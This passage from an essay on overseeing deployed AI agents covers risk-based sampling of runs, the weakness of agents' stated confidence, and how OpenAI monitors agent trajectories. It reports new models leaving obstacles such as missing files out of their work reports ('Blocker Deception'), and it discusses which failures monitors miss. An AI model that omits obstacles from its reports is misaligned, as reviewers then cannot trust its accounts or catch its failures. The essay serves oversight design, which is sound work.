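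Factories also watch for changes that nobody announced. They plot the number of defects in regular samples on a control chart and investigate when it goes above a preset limit. For the agent with 100 failures a day, a random daily sample of 1,000 runs contains one failure on average. A reasonable alarm would go off at five or more failures in a day's sample, which would happen by chance about once in nine months. But if the agent's failure rate tripled, the alarm would take five or six days on average to go off.

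The number of flagged runs would show a rise in failures sooner than the random sample would. If failures tripled, the monitor would flag about 1,270 runs on the first day instead of 1,089, a jump too large to be chance. But if an agent starts failing in a way the monitor wasn't built to detect, the slower random sample may be the only warning.

### Sampling by risk

A team without a good monitor can still do better than a purely random sample by reviewing risky runs more often. In this illustrative example, the 100 daily failures fall into three groups:

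| Kind of run | Runs per day | Failures | Cost of each failure | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and reversible | 90,000 | 72 | $50 | $3,600 |
| Long and reversible | 9,000 | 18 | $500 | $9,000 |
| Irreversible | 1,000 | 10 | $5,000 | $50,000 |

A random sample of 1,000 runs would include about 900 of the short ones and ten of the irreversible ones, and reviewing it would reveal one failure on average. Reviewing every irreversible run instead takes the same number of reviews and reveals ten failures, which account for 80 percent of the losses. Unlike approval in advance, a later review can only limit the damage and help the team avoid a repeat.

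The team still needs to review some runs from the other groups, or their failure rates will remain unknown. If it reads 300 runs from each group, a failure found in a long run counts as 30 failures in the estimate, and one found in a short run counts as 300. Finding a single failed short run on one day would therefore push the estimate to three times the true daily total. Because the team reviews so few of the common runs, it has to combine weeks of results to get a useful estimate.

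Task length is a useful but weak sign of risk. In tests by Khanal and colleagues, agents failed about twice as often on tasks longer than half an hour as on the shortest ones, so reviewers would find failures about twice as often in the long runs. In document processing, scores hardly fell with length, so reviewing more long runs would find few extra failures.

The number of actions in a run may be a better indicator of difficulty than the task's expected length. Rabanser and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models and many Claude models took more actions on harder tasks. An agent that takes 80 steps over something it normally does in 20 has probably run into trouble, and software can easily pick out such runs.

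METR included novelty among the features of messy real-world work that lower success rates, but it is harder to measure. One practical measure is how many runs of the same kind people have already reviewed. Applying Dodge's plan separately to each kind of task accounts for novelty automatically, because people review every run of a new kind of task until enough have passed review to switch to sampling.

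### What agents report about their own work

An agent's stated confidence is a weak guide for reviewers trying to find the runs that went badly. In the Princeton tests, agents reported higher confidence in successful runs than in failed ones only 54 to 75 percent of the time, depending on the agent.

A rough calculation shows how much such confidence is worth to reviewers. It assumes that confidence scores follow a bell curve, shifted downward for failures, and applies them to the agent with 100 failures a day:

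| Runs reviewed | Reviews per day | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,000 | 1 |
| Least confident runs, agent at 54% | 1,000 | 1 to 2 |
| Least confident runs, agent at 75% | 1,000 | 8 to 9 |
| Runs flagged by the monitor | 1,089 | 90 |

With the best of these agents, reviewing low-confidence runs finds several times as many failures as reviewing a random sample, and it requires only one extra question at the end of each run. But more than 90 of the 100 failures would come with too much confidence to get a review, so high confidence is no reason to skip one. Reviewers most need help on harder tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues found that stated confidence was somewhat less informative there, although models varied a good deal.

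An agent's written report can be a better guide than a confidence score when it includes what went wrong. If the agent writes that a file was missing and that it used last year's figures instead, a reviewer knows where to look. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, the two new models left such obstacles unmentioned more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

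OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behavior under the heading "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's summary that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, particularly those that resemble agents' ordinary work. The finding is therefore narrow, but it concerns information that reviewers depend on. When an agent leaves an obstacle out of its report, a failure that anyone could have spotted there can go unnoticed.

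Monitors and reviewers should read the record of what the agent did as well as its report. If a file is missing, the record normally contains an error message even if the agent never mentions it. A simple program could flag every run in which a tool returned an error that the agent didn't mention in its final report. Many of those runs would be fine, since agents often recover from errors, so the team would have to check how many false alarms the rule produced.

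### How OpenAI monitors its agents

OpenAI says it monitors every run of its agents in two large settings. Its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) describes "universal monitoring of full trajectories" for the company's own use of Astra and similar models. These trajectories are complete records of runs, including the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also monitors all external use of Astra in which the model calls tools, "with significant compute cost".

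An earlier OpenAI report, from March 2026, covered five months of monitoring across tens of millions of internal coding runs, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, and OpenAI's safety and security staff reviewed them. Many came from the company's own deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior. Apart from such tests, no conversation reached the highest severity level, which covers things like coherent scheming.

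Fewer than one run in 10,000 therefore led to a moderate alert. The monitor in the worked example would flag more than a hundred times as many. With so few alerts, OpenAI's staff can investigate each one thoroughly. But a monitor that missed most problems would also produce few alerts, so the low rate alone is weak evidence of how often the agents misbehaved.

OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but employees report what they notice, and those cases are probably also easy for a monitor to catch. A random sample of unflagged runs would be a stronger test of what the monitor misses. Even so, if reviewers read 30,000 of them and found no misbehavior, they could rule out only rates above about one in 10,000. At that rate, 20 million runs would include 2,000 missed cases, twice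 the number of alerts.

The same caution applies to comparisons between models. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that Astra misbehaved about half as often only if the monitor caught the same share of cases for both models and raised false alarms at similar rates. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged tasks from each model would help check this.

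These monitors also check for misaligned behavior, such as an agent going beyond what the user authorized. But most failures in ordinary work are mistakes, such as adding up the wrong column of a spreadsheet. Such a mistake breaks no rule, so a monitor for misbehavior may not flag it. A company that relies on its vendor's monitoring therefore still has to review the work for mistakes.
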